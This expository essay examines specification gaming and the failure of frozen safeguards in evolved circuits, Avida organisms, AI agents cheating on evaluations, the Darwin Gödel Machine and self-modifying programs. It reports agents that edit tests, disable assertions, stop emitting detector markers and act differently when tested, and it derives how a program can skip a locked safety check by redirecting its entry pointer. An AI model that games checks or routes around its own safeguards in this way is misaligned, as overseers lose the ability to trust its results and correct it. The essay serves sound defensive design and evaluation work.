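*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using a chip made of small logic cells that software can reconnect. Thompson fixed the positions of the input and output, limited the circuit to a block of 10 by 10 cells, and gave it no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals repeat, so there was no obvious way for the circuit to time them, and many people thought the task was impossible.

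The search controlled 1,800 bits that set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells. A program then picked cells at random, one at a time, and held each at a constant value, releasing it only if the circuit got worse. Thompson finished by hand, because holding some cells constant caused errors too small for the program to detect.

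The circuit needed 32 cells, some of which had no wired path to the output. Holding one of them constant still severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

Thompson deliberately let evolution use whatever physical effects the chip offered, so it's debatable whether the case counts as gaming. It's still relevant to anyone who freezes part of a system after deciding from a diagram that the rest can't affect it. The chip's wiring diagram was accurate, but it didn't show every way one cell could affect another.

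The circuit also depended on local conditions much less than Lehman and colleagues suggest. They write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited peculiarities of the particular chip. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the 10°C range it had experienced during evolution, and made occasional errors when a light bulb heated the chip to 43°C or open windows cooled it to 23.5°C. Thompson also tried the final population on a different area of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another circuit came within 0.1% of perfect.

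### The organisms that stopped copying during a test

Avida is a program in which digital organisms evolve. Each organism is a short string of commands that copies itself, sometimes with mutations. Organisms that perform certain calculations run faster, so they copy themselves more often. Lehman and colleagues recount that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To isolate that effect, he had to stop them from also evolving to copy themselves faster.

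Under Ofria's rule, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rule did not restrict the mutations themselves. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

This happened because the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so the test recorded no improvement. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors. No organism had to plan this, because the test removed every improvement it could detect and only the undetected ones were left to spread.

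Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the useful calculations only some of the time. An organism that performs a calculation with probability p passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and afterwards gets the benefit a fraction p of the time. Its expected gain is therefore roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

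Ofria finally succeeded by dropping the separate test. He tracked actual copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors. Because the rule now applied to the behaviour he cared about where it occurred, organisms no longer benefited from behaving differently in a test. This method required continuous monitoring of the whole population.

This story has also changed a little between tellings. Discover (2005) describes the experiment as a test of what would happen if organisms could not adapt, and doesn't mention the study of harmful mutations.

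### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

To find out whether AI agents had cheated on its evaluations, CAISI had language models search its old logs, and people then checked every apparent success. CAISI's *Background* explains that a solution is cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended, because a score obtained through a loophole is misleading either way. This standard lets us compare language models with evolved circuits, which have no intentions.

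The successful cases fit the same four groups. The agent that disabled an assertion edited a check. In a security test, an agent had to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding, but it flooded the server with random data instead. That met the wording of the grading rule, which checked only whether the server had stopped. Other agents had internet access to install software and used it to look up published solutions. The evaluators knew about the connection but hadn't treated it as a source of answers.

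Hamin and Edelman report that successful cheating appeared in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. These are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases. The highest figure comes from the security test, where several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests that the cheating was due to the tasks as much as to the models.

CAISI also recorded failed attempts, which is unusual. In a benchmark where agents repair real software, several models edited the tests used to grade their work. The scoring system restores the original tests before grading, so the edits never helped. In the security test, some models weakened a local copy of the server's code, which did not affect the real server. Agents often guessed at secret codes in hacking puzzles, but never guessed one correctly. Failed attempts like these were much more common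 than successes, so recording only the successes would have left out these attempts and the protection that stopped them.

These results concern models from 2025 and earlier. A more recent study, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), found that every model it tested gamed the specification in most of eight purpose-built settings, five of which did not involve coding.

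### How far to trust the catalogs

The catalogs are good evidence about which types of route to check, because one working example proves that a route exists. The radio shows that a search can use parts of its surroundings that aren't on the component list, even if this rarely happens.

The two catalogs are poor evidence of how often constraints fail. To estimate a failure rate, we would need to know how many comparable experiments were run, including those where nothing odd happened, and neither catalog counts them. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from the replies. They suggest surveying researchers to learn how common surprises are, but a survey would still depend on what people remember and report.

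Selection probably distorts the record in both directions. Striking stories are more likely to get into a catalog, which makes gaming look common. But Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, so many failures never appear in print. And a catalog can include only the cases that somebody noticed. Ofria noticed because copying rates rose when they should have stayed level, but an optimizer that gets around a rule without causing a visible anomaly goes unrecorded.

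The quality of the sources varies too. Most entries in the spreadsheet cite a paper, but one relies on a tweet about a robot vacuum that learned to drive backwards because it had no bump sensors at the back. Another relies on a Hacker News comment. The entry for an agent that made a key reappear in a video game includes a note that this may be an intended feature of the game. It's worth reading the original source before redesigning a system because of an entry.

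Complete logs would solve part of the problem, because they include the uneventful runs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators share them where possible. The organizers of the software-repair benchmark had already done so, so when users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's version history, it was possible to assess how much this had affected the published rankings.

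For older experiments, constraints that held are easier to find in the methods sections of papers than in the catalogs. Thompson, for example, adjusted the scoring formula so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. Without that adjustment, the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson also shuffled the test signals before every trial. Nearly two decades later, another team evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which items were food and which were poison, but presented the two in strict alternation. Networks evolved that ignored the items and followed the alternation. The spreadsheet includes that failure, but its entry on Thompson's chip omits the shuffling.

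## Check that the frozen part stays in force when the rest is rewritten

Some systems rewrite their own code, including the code that does the rewriting. If a designer freezes a safety check inside such a system, the system might delete the check. It might also leave the check unchanged but write new code that never calls it, which a file comparison would miss.

### A program that can replace its own kernel

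Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, whose result on undecidable improvement came up earlier, published a theorem in July 2026 about which parts of a self-modifying program can change. Their program e has the following layout, where ∥ joins two stretches of code:

e = φ(H) ∥ H, with H = K ∥ ⟨M, V, T, ℓ⟩ ∥ P

H is the body, which does the work. φ(H) is a description of the body, from which the program can reconstruct its full text. (It can't simply store a literal copy of that text, because a part is always shorter than the whole.) The body has three regions:

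- The kernel K simulates the program, supplies it with its own text and supervises the process.
- The parameter block stores a modification procedure M, an evaluator V, a limit T on the number of simulated steps, and an entry pointer ℓ, which marks where in the code execution starts.
- The payload P can hold anything.

In each round, the program simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the result with V, and uses M to write a new version, which runs in the next round:

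e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here f_T is the limited simulation. Each stage also passes the program's text along, so M has something to edit.

By the completeness theorem, some sequence of rounds leads from a program of this kind to any text, so no region of the body is exempt from change. To reach a given text, M can step through all possible payloads, shortest first, until the payload holds that text, and then output that text as the next version.

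The kernel is the hardest region to replace, because it carries out the replacement. A program that overwrites the instruction it is currently executing will usually break. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang avoid this with three steps, each of which leaves a working program:

1. **Install.** Write a new kernel K′ into the payload, where it is only data.
2. **Delegate.** Change the entry pointer so that the next round starts at K′. The old kernel is now only data.
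3. **Rewrite.** Overwrite the old kernel with anything.

So no safety rule is guaranteed just because it is written into such a program. The evaluator could veto changes to the rule, but the evaluator is also part of the program, so one step can replace it and a later step can change the rule. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that unconditional protection needs a boundary outside the program, such as hardware or a surrounding system that the program can't write to.

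### How much the theorem proves

The theorem assumes that the program can write to every region of its body, so it doesn't show that an external lock fails. Its corollary is a recommendation to use one.

The result also concerns what a program can reach rather than what an optimizer will choose. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. A real evaluator would reject many, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that this affects which paths a system takes.

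The proof is also limited because it reaches arbitrary targets by swapping in whichever M and V it needs. Under the paper's definitions, the M and V that a program stores fully determine its next version, so each program has only one possible future. A program whose M never changes the kernel will therefore keep its kernel forever. One example is the procedure that steps through payloads, since it changes only the payload.

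So the theorem describes what this design allows if the edits can be chosen freely. That fits a system where a language model proposes the edits, because nobody can list its proposals in advance. But if M is short and fixed, a designer may be able to prove that a rule inside the program survives.

### Derivation: a locked kernel with an editable pointer

The paper doesn't discuss partial locks, but we can work out their effects from the layout it describes. Suppose the kernel K contains a safety check and an external lock prevents changes to K's text. The program can still edit everything else.

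1. The program writes K′, a copy of K without the safety check, into the payload. The lock doesn't cover the payload.
2. The program points ℓ at K′. The lock doesn't cover the parameter block either.
3. From the next round on, K′ does everything K did except the check. The lock prevents the program from overwriting K, but it no longer needs to.

K is still byte-for-byte identical to the stored copy, so every comparison passes, but the safety check never runs again. The check meets Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, but not his requirement that it always be invoked.

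This derivation assumes that nothing blocks step 2. Suppose instead that K inspects every new version before that version runs and rejects any whose pointer doesn't lead to K. If the pointer leads to K in one round, K runs and ensures that the pointer leads to K in the next round, and the same holds for every later round. This works only if K makes the final decision on each new version. In Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's design, M makes that decision.

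Locking the pointer as well would make K run in every round, but K would still use whatever V and T were in the parameter block. If T were set to 1, for instance, the evaluator would receive only one step of the program's behaviour.

| What the lock covers | What the program can still change | What happens to the check in K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | The program can delete it. |
| K | The pointer, M, V, T and the payload | Its text survives, but it may never run. |
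| K and the pointer | M, V, T and the payload | It runs, but may rely on a useless evaluation. |
| K and the parameter block | The payload | It runs with its original evaluator and settings. |

The last row is the safest, but it fixes M, so the program can no longer improve the way it improves itself. Even then, something has to read the pointer and execute the code. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) notes that a machine following a fixed table of rules stays fixed only if it also can't modify the interpreter that reads the table.

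Ordinary software has many equivalents of the entry pointer, including configuration files, scheduled jobs and import statements. In Python, `import prepare` normally loads the first file with that name that it finds on a search path, and a script can change the path. An agent could therefore leave a locked `prepare.py` untouched and load a different file with the same name.

### EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine

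EURISKO, an early self-modifying program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, had a related problem. It invented its own heuristics, or rules of thumb, for tasks such as designing fleets for a space combat game. It stored these heuristics, and even the loop that chose what to work on next, in the same form as the concepts it studied, so it could modify all of them.

Each concept in EURISKO had a slot called "My Creator". According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, all the slots held Lenat's name at first, but a growing number came to hold the name of the heuristic that had produced the concept. LessWrong's history of the program describes a heuristic that entered its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, so EURISKO used it more often. The heuristic gained credit by editing the records that the rule for assigning credit relied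 on, so it didn't need to edit the rule itself.

Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics. Luckily, EURISKO deleted that one first. The heuristics could also modify any safeguard written in the same code, so Lenat eventually prevented them from modifying a small core of the code.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. Each agent is a code repository built around a language model with frozen weights. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it write a modified version of itself. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The agents can't modify the archive or how the system picks agents from it. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on a benchmark of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%.

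In a separate run, the researchers tried to fix a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's result as plain text without calling the tool. It once wrote that six tests had passed, though none had run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, explains that these fake logs stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

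To detect the fault, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it called a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each task earned up to 1 point if the log contained no imitation, and only then could it earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model. The score was the average over three tasks, so the maximum was 2. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

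Two of the agents produced over 150 rounds stand out:

- **Node 96** scored 1.67, or five of the six available points, without gaming the score. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting tool calls from the text when no tool had run.
- **Node 114** scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers and recorded tool calls in another format. The model could still fake tool calls, but the detector no longer had any markers to find.

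Node 114 broke an instruction, but no technical barrier stood in its way, because the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent and the agent was free to edit it. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether an agent could have bypassed markers written by a program it couldn't edit. The agent's purpose is also unclear. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which a programmer might make innocently. Selection by score would favour the change whatever its purpose.

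Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that agents gamed the score this way less often when they couldn't see the checking functions, but some gaming continued. Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive, which records every change to every agent. For future systems, Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. By the derivation above, whatever starts that part would need the same protection.

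### What later versions unfroze

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure turned test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the whole procedure for proposing changes editable and also tested the effect of freezing it. On a task predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the median test score was 0.71 when agents could edit the procedure and 0 when they had to keep the initial one. The initial agent scored 0 because it didn't give answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. Even so, a difference this large gives designers a strong reason to unfreeze such parts.

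Parent selection and evaluation stayed fixed in the main experiments, which the researchers say helped with stability and safety. The agents also had no access to the final test tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that this prevents the agents from learning the test answers, but not from gaming the training score.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another recent system, also lets the evaluation change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe evaluators and agents that evolve together within limited periods, which keep the target from shifting constantly. Koch argues that any definite evaluation needs some criterion that stays stable throughout, though the criterion can change afterwards. A designer who relies on a frozen evaluator should therefore ask how long it stays frozen and what will be used to evaluate its replacement.

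### The Gödel machine

The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, demands a proof before every rewrite. Its initial software contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's software, together with a proof that running it now is better than not running it:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

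Here s(t₁) is the machine's state at time t₁, Env(t₁) is the state of its environment, and u is a utility function, typically the machine's expected reward over its remaining lifetime. Setting the switch bit to 1 starts the rewrite. Leaving it at 0 continues the search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, an accepted rewrite is better than waiting for an alternative.

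A routine called `check()` tests whether the last line of the proof has this form. In the initial software, only `check()` can set the switch bit or start the rewriting program. Once started, however, that program can change almost everything. The hardware fixes only three things:

- the rules by which the machine moves from one state to the next
- the clock
- the storage for inputs from outside, which include the reward

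The proof searcher, the axioms, the utility function and `check()` itself are ordinary software. The machine can remove `check()` if `check()` first accepts a proof that doing so is useful. Schmidhuber gives an example in which the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, forever. In that case the machine may delete its proof searcher.

Schmidhuber also considers whether the machine could adopt a bogus utility function that assigns it huge rewards. The machine would first have to prove that the change is useful according to its present utility function, and this requirement would normally rule the change out. A safety rule that doesn't count toward utility has no such protection. If obeying the rule reduces reward at all, dropping it is an improvement, and the machine can drop it once it proves this. Schmidhuber also describes a variant that accepts any change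 that is provably no worse, so it could drop a rule even if obeying it didn't reduce reward.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a version of their program with a proof-checking evaluator makes the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine. They note that the text of the axioms is editable in both, so only the evaluation protects that text. The axioms must also be true. If they misdescribe the hardware or the environment, a harmful change can be approved on the basis of a valid proof.

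According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, most changes to AI systems cannot in practice be proven useful, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

### Rules for successors

A rule that a system may not edit itself has to cover its successors as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents obey the literal rule, since each parent stays in the archive unchanged and all the changes appear in its offspring. More generally, a system that can write and run code can build a new system without the old one's restrictions.

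It is hard to say what counts as a successor, because the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Koch makes the same point about whether a system modifies itself. In autoresearch, every experiment produces a new training script and a new neural network. If each of these is a successor, a ban on building successors would forbid every experiment. A more practical rule sets conditions that every successor must meet.

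One way to enforce the conditions is with an external gate. The Darwin Gödel Machine's outer loop is such a gate because it tests every new agent, regardless of how the parent built it. The gate works only if new agents can't run anywhere else, so it depends on the sandbox that confines them.

The other way is for each system to check its own successors. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes that an agent should take no action without a proof that the action is safe, and create no agent that lacks both restrictions. This passes the rule to every later agent, but the commenter notes that it would also stop those agents from improving their basic logic.

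If an agent's successor may differ from it and perhaps be more capable, the agent has to prove that the successor is safe. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines tiling agents as agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. To trust its successor, an agent should be able to prove that whatever the successor concludes will be true. A theorem of logic makes this difficult, a problem researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

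Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T that includes arithmetic, and write □A for "T proves A". The agent wants to build a successor that also reasons in T and acts only when it has proved an action safe. It can't examine every action b in advance, because a better successor will think of actions that it hasn't. So it needs a general argument:

1. If the successor does b, it has proved in T that b is safe: □Safe(b).
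2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe: □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. Therefore, anything the successor does is safe.

T generally can't prove step 2, even though it sounds obvious. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. So the agent can justify step 2 only for actions that T already proves safe, which defeats the purpose of a general argument. If T could prove step 2 for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

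The agent could reason in a stronger theory, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, and then approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor would need its own successor to reason in a weaker theory, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

The Gödel machine has the same difficulty when the argument for a rewrite relies on later rewrites being good just because the machine will have proved them useful. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang avoid this by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave after that.

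Another option is to keep the checker the same for all generations. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, would rather assume a "fixed meta level" than require a solution to the Löbian obstacle. The optimizer of Ye and colleagues does this on a small scale, using Lean to check a proof for every rewritten function. New agents could replace the old ones without anyone having to trust their reasoning, because Lean's kernel would still check each proof. The designers assume that the kernel is sound, so the system doesn't have to prove it.

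Because the checker is frozen, successors can't improve it, even if they find a better one. It also covers only the actions that pass through it, so a successor running on another machine could act without submitting a proof.

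## Search the permitted programs for the forbidden behaviour

We found the route around a locked kernel by hand. Program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, can do part of this work. To test a constraint, a designer can specify the behaviour the constraint is supposed to prevent and restrict the synthesizer to programs the constraint permits.

Alur, Bodik and colleagues, in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, give such problems a standard form. Each problem has a grammar G, which is the set of rules that define which programs the synthesizer may write, and a specification φ, which is a formula relating a program's output to its input. The task is to find a program e in G such that:

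φ(e, x) holds for every input x

If φ describes the forbidden behaviour, any program the synthesizer finds is a way around the constraint. If no program in the grammar can satisfy φ, then φ is unrealizable, and proving this shows that the constraint blocks the behaviour. If the search runs out of time with neither result, we still don't know whether the constraint blocks it.

### Counterexample-guided search

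A program that takes whole numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, so a synthesizer can't try them all. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis works with a short list of inputs instead, and adds to it as needed:

1. A learner looks for a program that meets φ on every input in the list.
2. A verifier, usually an automatic solver for logical formulas, looks for any input at all on which that program breaks φ.
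3. If the verifier proves that there is no such input, the search has succeeded. If it finds one, that input joins the list and the learner tries again.

If the learner proves in step 1 that no permitted program fits the list, φ is unrealizable, because a program that fails on the list can't succeed on every input.

Suppose the forbidden behaviour is returning the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. Then φ requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The grammar allows x, y, 0, 1, addition, subtraction, comparisons and if-then-else. Alur and colleagues show what happens when the learner tries small expressions first:

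| Candidate | Input on which it fails | Its output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y, else x | None | | |

The learner generated about 200 expressions but sent only these five to the verifier, since the list of inputs ruled out the rest. It also saved work by keeping only one expression from each group that gave the same outputs on the whole list.

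Now suppose the designer bans everything except x, y, 0, 1 and addition. Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, show that the same four inputs now prove that no permitted expression, however long, always returns the larger number. Every permitted expression equals ax + by + c, where a, b and c are non-negative whole numbers. The input (0, 0) requires c = 0, then (0, 1) requires b = 1 and (1, 0) requires a = 1. That leaves only x + y, which returns 2 on (1, 1) instead of 1.

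### Banning the XOR gate

Circuits with two inputs are small enough for us to check everything. An XOR gate ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Suppose a designer bans XOR gates but allows AND, OR and NOT. Four gates are then enough to get XOR back, as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y):

| x | y | x OR y | x AND y | NOT (x AND y) | Final AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
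| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the designer also bans NOT, leaving only AND and OR. Two inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. We start with x and y, and a single gate can give us either x AND y or x OR y. Combining any two of these four functions produces one of the four again. For example, x AND (x OR y) is the same as x. So a circuit of AND and OR gates can compute only 4 of the 16 functions, no matter how many gates it has, and XOR isn't one of them.

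We can also prove this without listing the functions. AND and OR are both monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Any circuit made of monotone gates is monotone too, because a rise in an input can only cause rises further along. XOR isn't monotone, since changing its inputs from (0, 1) to (1, 1) lowers its output from 1 to 0. Therefore no circuit of AND and OR gates computes XOR.

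Monotonicity doesn't rule out every function that AND and OR can't produce. Six of the 16 functions are monotone, including the constants 0 and 1, which AND and OR can't produce either. AND and OR both output 0 when all their inputs are 0 and 1 when all their inputs are 1, so no circuit made from them can always output 1 or always output 0.

### Post's theorem

In 1941 the logician Emil Post published a complete account of which Boolean functions can be built from which others. One result concerns five classes of function:

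- **Falsity-preserving:** the output is 0 when every input is 0.
- **Truth-preserving:** the output is 1 when every input is 1.
- **Monotone:** changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0.
- **Affine:** each input either always flips the output when it changes or never affects it.
- **Self-dual:** flipping all the inputs flips the output.

Each class is closed, so a circuit made only of gates from one class computes a function in that class. Post's completeness theorem states that a set of gates can build every Boolean function if and only if no single class contains the whole set. (This ignores functions with no inputs at all.)

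| Class | AND | OR | NOT | XOR | NAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Truth-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Monotone | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Affine | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-dual | No | No | Yes | No | No |

To prove that a ban works, it is enough to find a class that contains every permitted gate but not the forbidden function. AND and OR cannot build XOR, because both belong to the monotone class and XOR does not. The truth-preserving class works equally well for this proof. If the permitted gates are NOT and XOR, they cannot build AND, which is outside the affine class that contains them. NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, belongs to none of the five classes. It can therefore build every function by itself, so banning any other gate is pointless while NAND is permitted.

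The theorem shows whether a set of gates can build every function, but a designer usually cares about one. A set that can't build every function may still build that one. For example, AND and XOR are both falsity-preserving, so they can't produce NOT, but they can produce OR as (x XOR y) XOR (x AND y).

The five classes can also fail to show that a ban works. AND gates alone can't produce OR, yet OR belongs to all three classes that contain AND. Proving that AND can't produce OR requires a different property. If a circuit of AND gates outputs 1 for two input combinations, it also outputs 1 for the combination that has a 1 only where both of them do. OR lacks this property because it outputs 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but 0 for (0, 0).

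Post classified all the closed sets of Boolean functions, including the one that AND generates. But if signals can take three values instead of two, there are uncountably many closed sets, so no list can include them all.

The method still works for ordinary programs. To prove that a behaviour is out of reach, a designer needs an invariant, which here means a property that satisfies three conditions:

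1. The starting materials, such as the inputs and permitted constants, have the property.
2. Every permitted part preserves it.
3. The forbidden behaviour lacks it.

The designer then has to check each part only once, even if the parts can form infinitely many programs. Every unreachable behaviour has some invariant that rules it out, because "a permitted program can compute this" is itself one. But that invariant is no help in a proof, so the difficulty is finding one simple enough to check.

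### Automatic proofs for infinite grammars

No algorithm can decide, for every grammar and specification, whether the grammar permits a program that meets the specification. This limit is similar to Rice's theorem. Tools can still answer the question in many individual cases.

Hu and colleagues built a tool called NOPE that turns the question into one for existing program-analysis software. NOPE writes a program that assembles an expression from the grammar by making arbitrary choices. The program evaluates the same expression on several inputs at once by making the same choices for each, then asserts that at least one output is wrong. If the analysis software proves that this assertion always holds, no permitted expression meets φ. This took half a second for the addition-only grammar above.

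The team tested NOPE on 132 variants of problems from a synthesis competition. Each variant restricted the grammar with the aim of making the problem unsolvable, for example by allowing one fewer if-then-else than the solution needed. NOPE proved 59 of them unsolvable, and the existing synthesizers timed out on all 59.

*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) introduces a second tool, NAY, which works out the set of all outputs that the grammar can produce on the chosen inputs. In one example, an expression is either 0 or x + x + x plus another permitted expression, and the target is 2x + 2. When x = 1, the permitted expressions can produce only 0, 3, 6 and so on, but the target is 4. NAY proved 70 of the 132 problems unrealizable, including 11 that NOPE couldn't. Hu and colleagues prove that, in principle,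 their method always gives an answer for whole-number arithmetic with if-then-else and a finite list of inputs, but the running time rises steeply with the number of inputs.

Some problems are unrealizable, but testing a finite list of inputs can't show it. Hu, Breck and colleagues give the example of a grammar with 0, 1, addition, and if-then-else with conditions that test whether x equals some expression. The target is to return x, but the grammar doesn't allow x as an output. Each program can return only finitely many different numbers, so none can return x for every x. Yet for any finite list of inputs, some program passes by using a lookup table, such as "if x = 3 return 3, else if x = 8 return 8". The MEGA system bans lookup tables like this.

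*Unrealizability Logic* (Kim, D'Antoni and Reps, 2022) provides rules for proving statements about infinitely many programs and inputs at once. In one example, a program may repeatedly add 2 to a number or repeatedly add 3, but may not mix the two. No such program can start from a multiple of 6 and end one above a multiple of 6, because adding 2s always gives an even number, adding 3s always gives a multiple of 3, and a number one above a multiple of 6 is neither. A program allowed to mix them could do it by adding 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

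The choice of invariant matters even in this small example. A program that starts from a multiple of 6 always ends with a number that leaves a remainder of 0, 2, 3 or 4 when divided by 6. But induction on that statement fails, because the number may no longer be a multiple of 6 after the first addition, so the statement doesn't apply to the next step. Evenness works because adding 2 to an even number always gives another even number.

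*Automating Unrealizability Logic* (Nagy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents WULDO, the first tool to construct such proofs automatically. It can handle a lookup-table problem much like the one above if it is given the invariant that each program's outputs have some upper limit. It can sometimes find the invariant itself, but for harder problems a person has to supply it. WULDO can also reuse an invariant it has proved for one part of a grammar to answer other questions, which made verification nearly twice as fast. The team also found an error in the original proof that the logic's rules were complete for programs with loops. The rules remain sound, so proofs made with them still hold, but some true statements about loops may have no proof.

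*Completeness of Synthesis under Realizability Assumptions using Superposition* (2026) also improves the search for routes. It deals with specifications that mention symbols the program itself may not use, a restriction that closely resembles a ban on certain operations. Its method is guaranteed to find a permitted program if one exists, but the guarantee sets no time limit and doesn't cover the case in which no such program exists.

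These proof tools work best on small languages. Most of the benchmark grammars that NOPE and NAY could handle had only a few kinds of subexpression, and the largest had 29. Nobody could use them to check everything an agent might write in autoresearch's `train.py`. They are more useful when a designer can confine the optimizer to a small language, such as one for scoring formulas or filtering rules. For ordinary code, a designer can have an AI agent look for routes and check each one separately. This search has the same limits as Anderson's tiger teams.

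### When the search finds nothing

Many synthesizers try programs in order of size, so an unsuccessful search often ends with a statement such as "no program with up to n operations has this behaviour". A program with n + 1 operations could still have it.

A search of every circuit with up to three AND, OR and NOT gates finds no XOR, although four gates are enough. XOR isn't monotone, so it needs a NOT gate, which leaves at most two AND or OR gates. The later of those two must have x or y, possibly negated, as an input, because taking both inputs from the earlier gate would add nothing useful. But one value of that input fixes the gate's output, whereas XOR always depends on both inputs. A designer who stopped at three gates would have correctly proved that circuits that small can't compute XOR, but would wrongly believe that the ban prevents it in larger ones.

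The gap can be as wide as we like. If the only permitted expressions are 0 and "an earlier expression plus 1", then producing 1,000 takes 1,000 additions, and a search limited to 999 additions won't find a way to produce it.

A search that keeps track of functions instead of program sizes is an exception. With AND and OR, combining the four known functions in every possible way produced nothing new, so we could stop. A search can end like this whenever the permitted programs compute only finitely many different functions and the search tries every combination of the functions it has found.

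Time limits cause the same problem as size limits. Alur and colleagues asked three synthesizers to write a function that finds an item's position in a sorted list of fixed length. None found one within five minutes for lists longer than four items, although such functions exist.

The benchmark researchers had tried to make some of the 132 problems unsolvable by allowing one fewer addition than they thought the solution needed. While testing NAY, Hu and colleagues discovered that three of these problems still had solutions, and had to tighten the limits further. NOPE had timed out on all three, and it would have been a mistake to treat those time-outs as evidence that the restriction worked.

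### Stating the forbidden behaviour

A proof of unrealizability rules out only the behaviour that φ describes. The standard definition requires φ to hold for *every* input, so a permitted program might still behave in the forbidden way on most inputs. For example, if only AND and OR gates are permitted, a single OR gate matches XOR on three of the four input combinations. If that would already be harmful, φ should require a match on only those three, and the search would find the OR gate immediately. A designer should therefore write φ to describe the mildest version of the behaviour that they want to prevent.

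A specification can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the constraint. *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) gives the example of finding a real number y such that 0.9 < x² + y² < 1. No such y exists when x = 2, so current solvers report the problem as unrealizable, even though a program could find y for many other values of x. A designer might wrongly attribute this result to the ban. To check, the designer can repeat the search with the same φ and a grammar that includes the banned parts. If that search doesn't find a program either, φ may be at fault.

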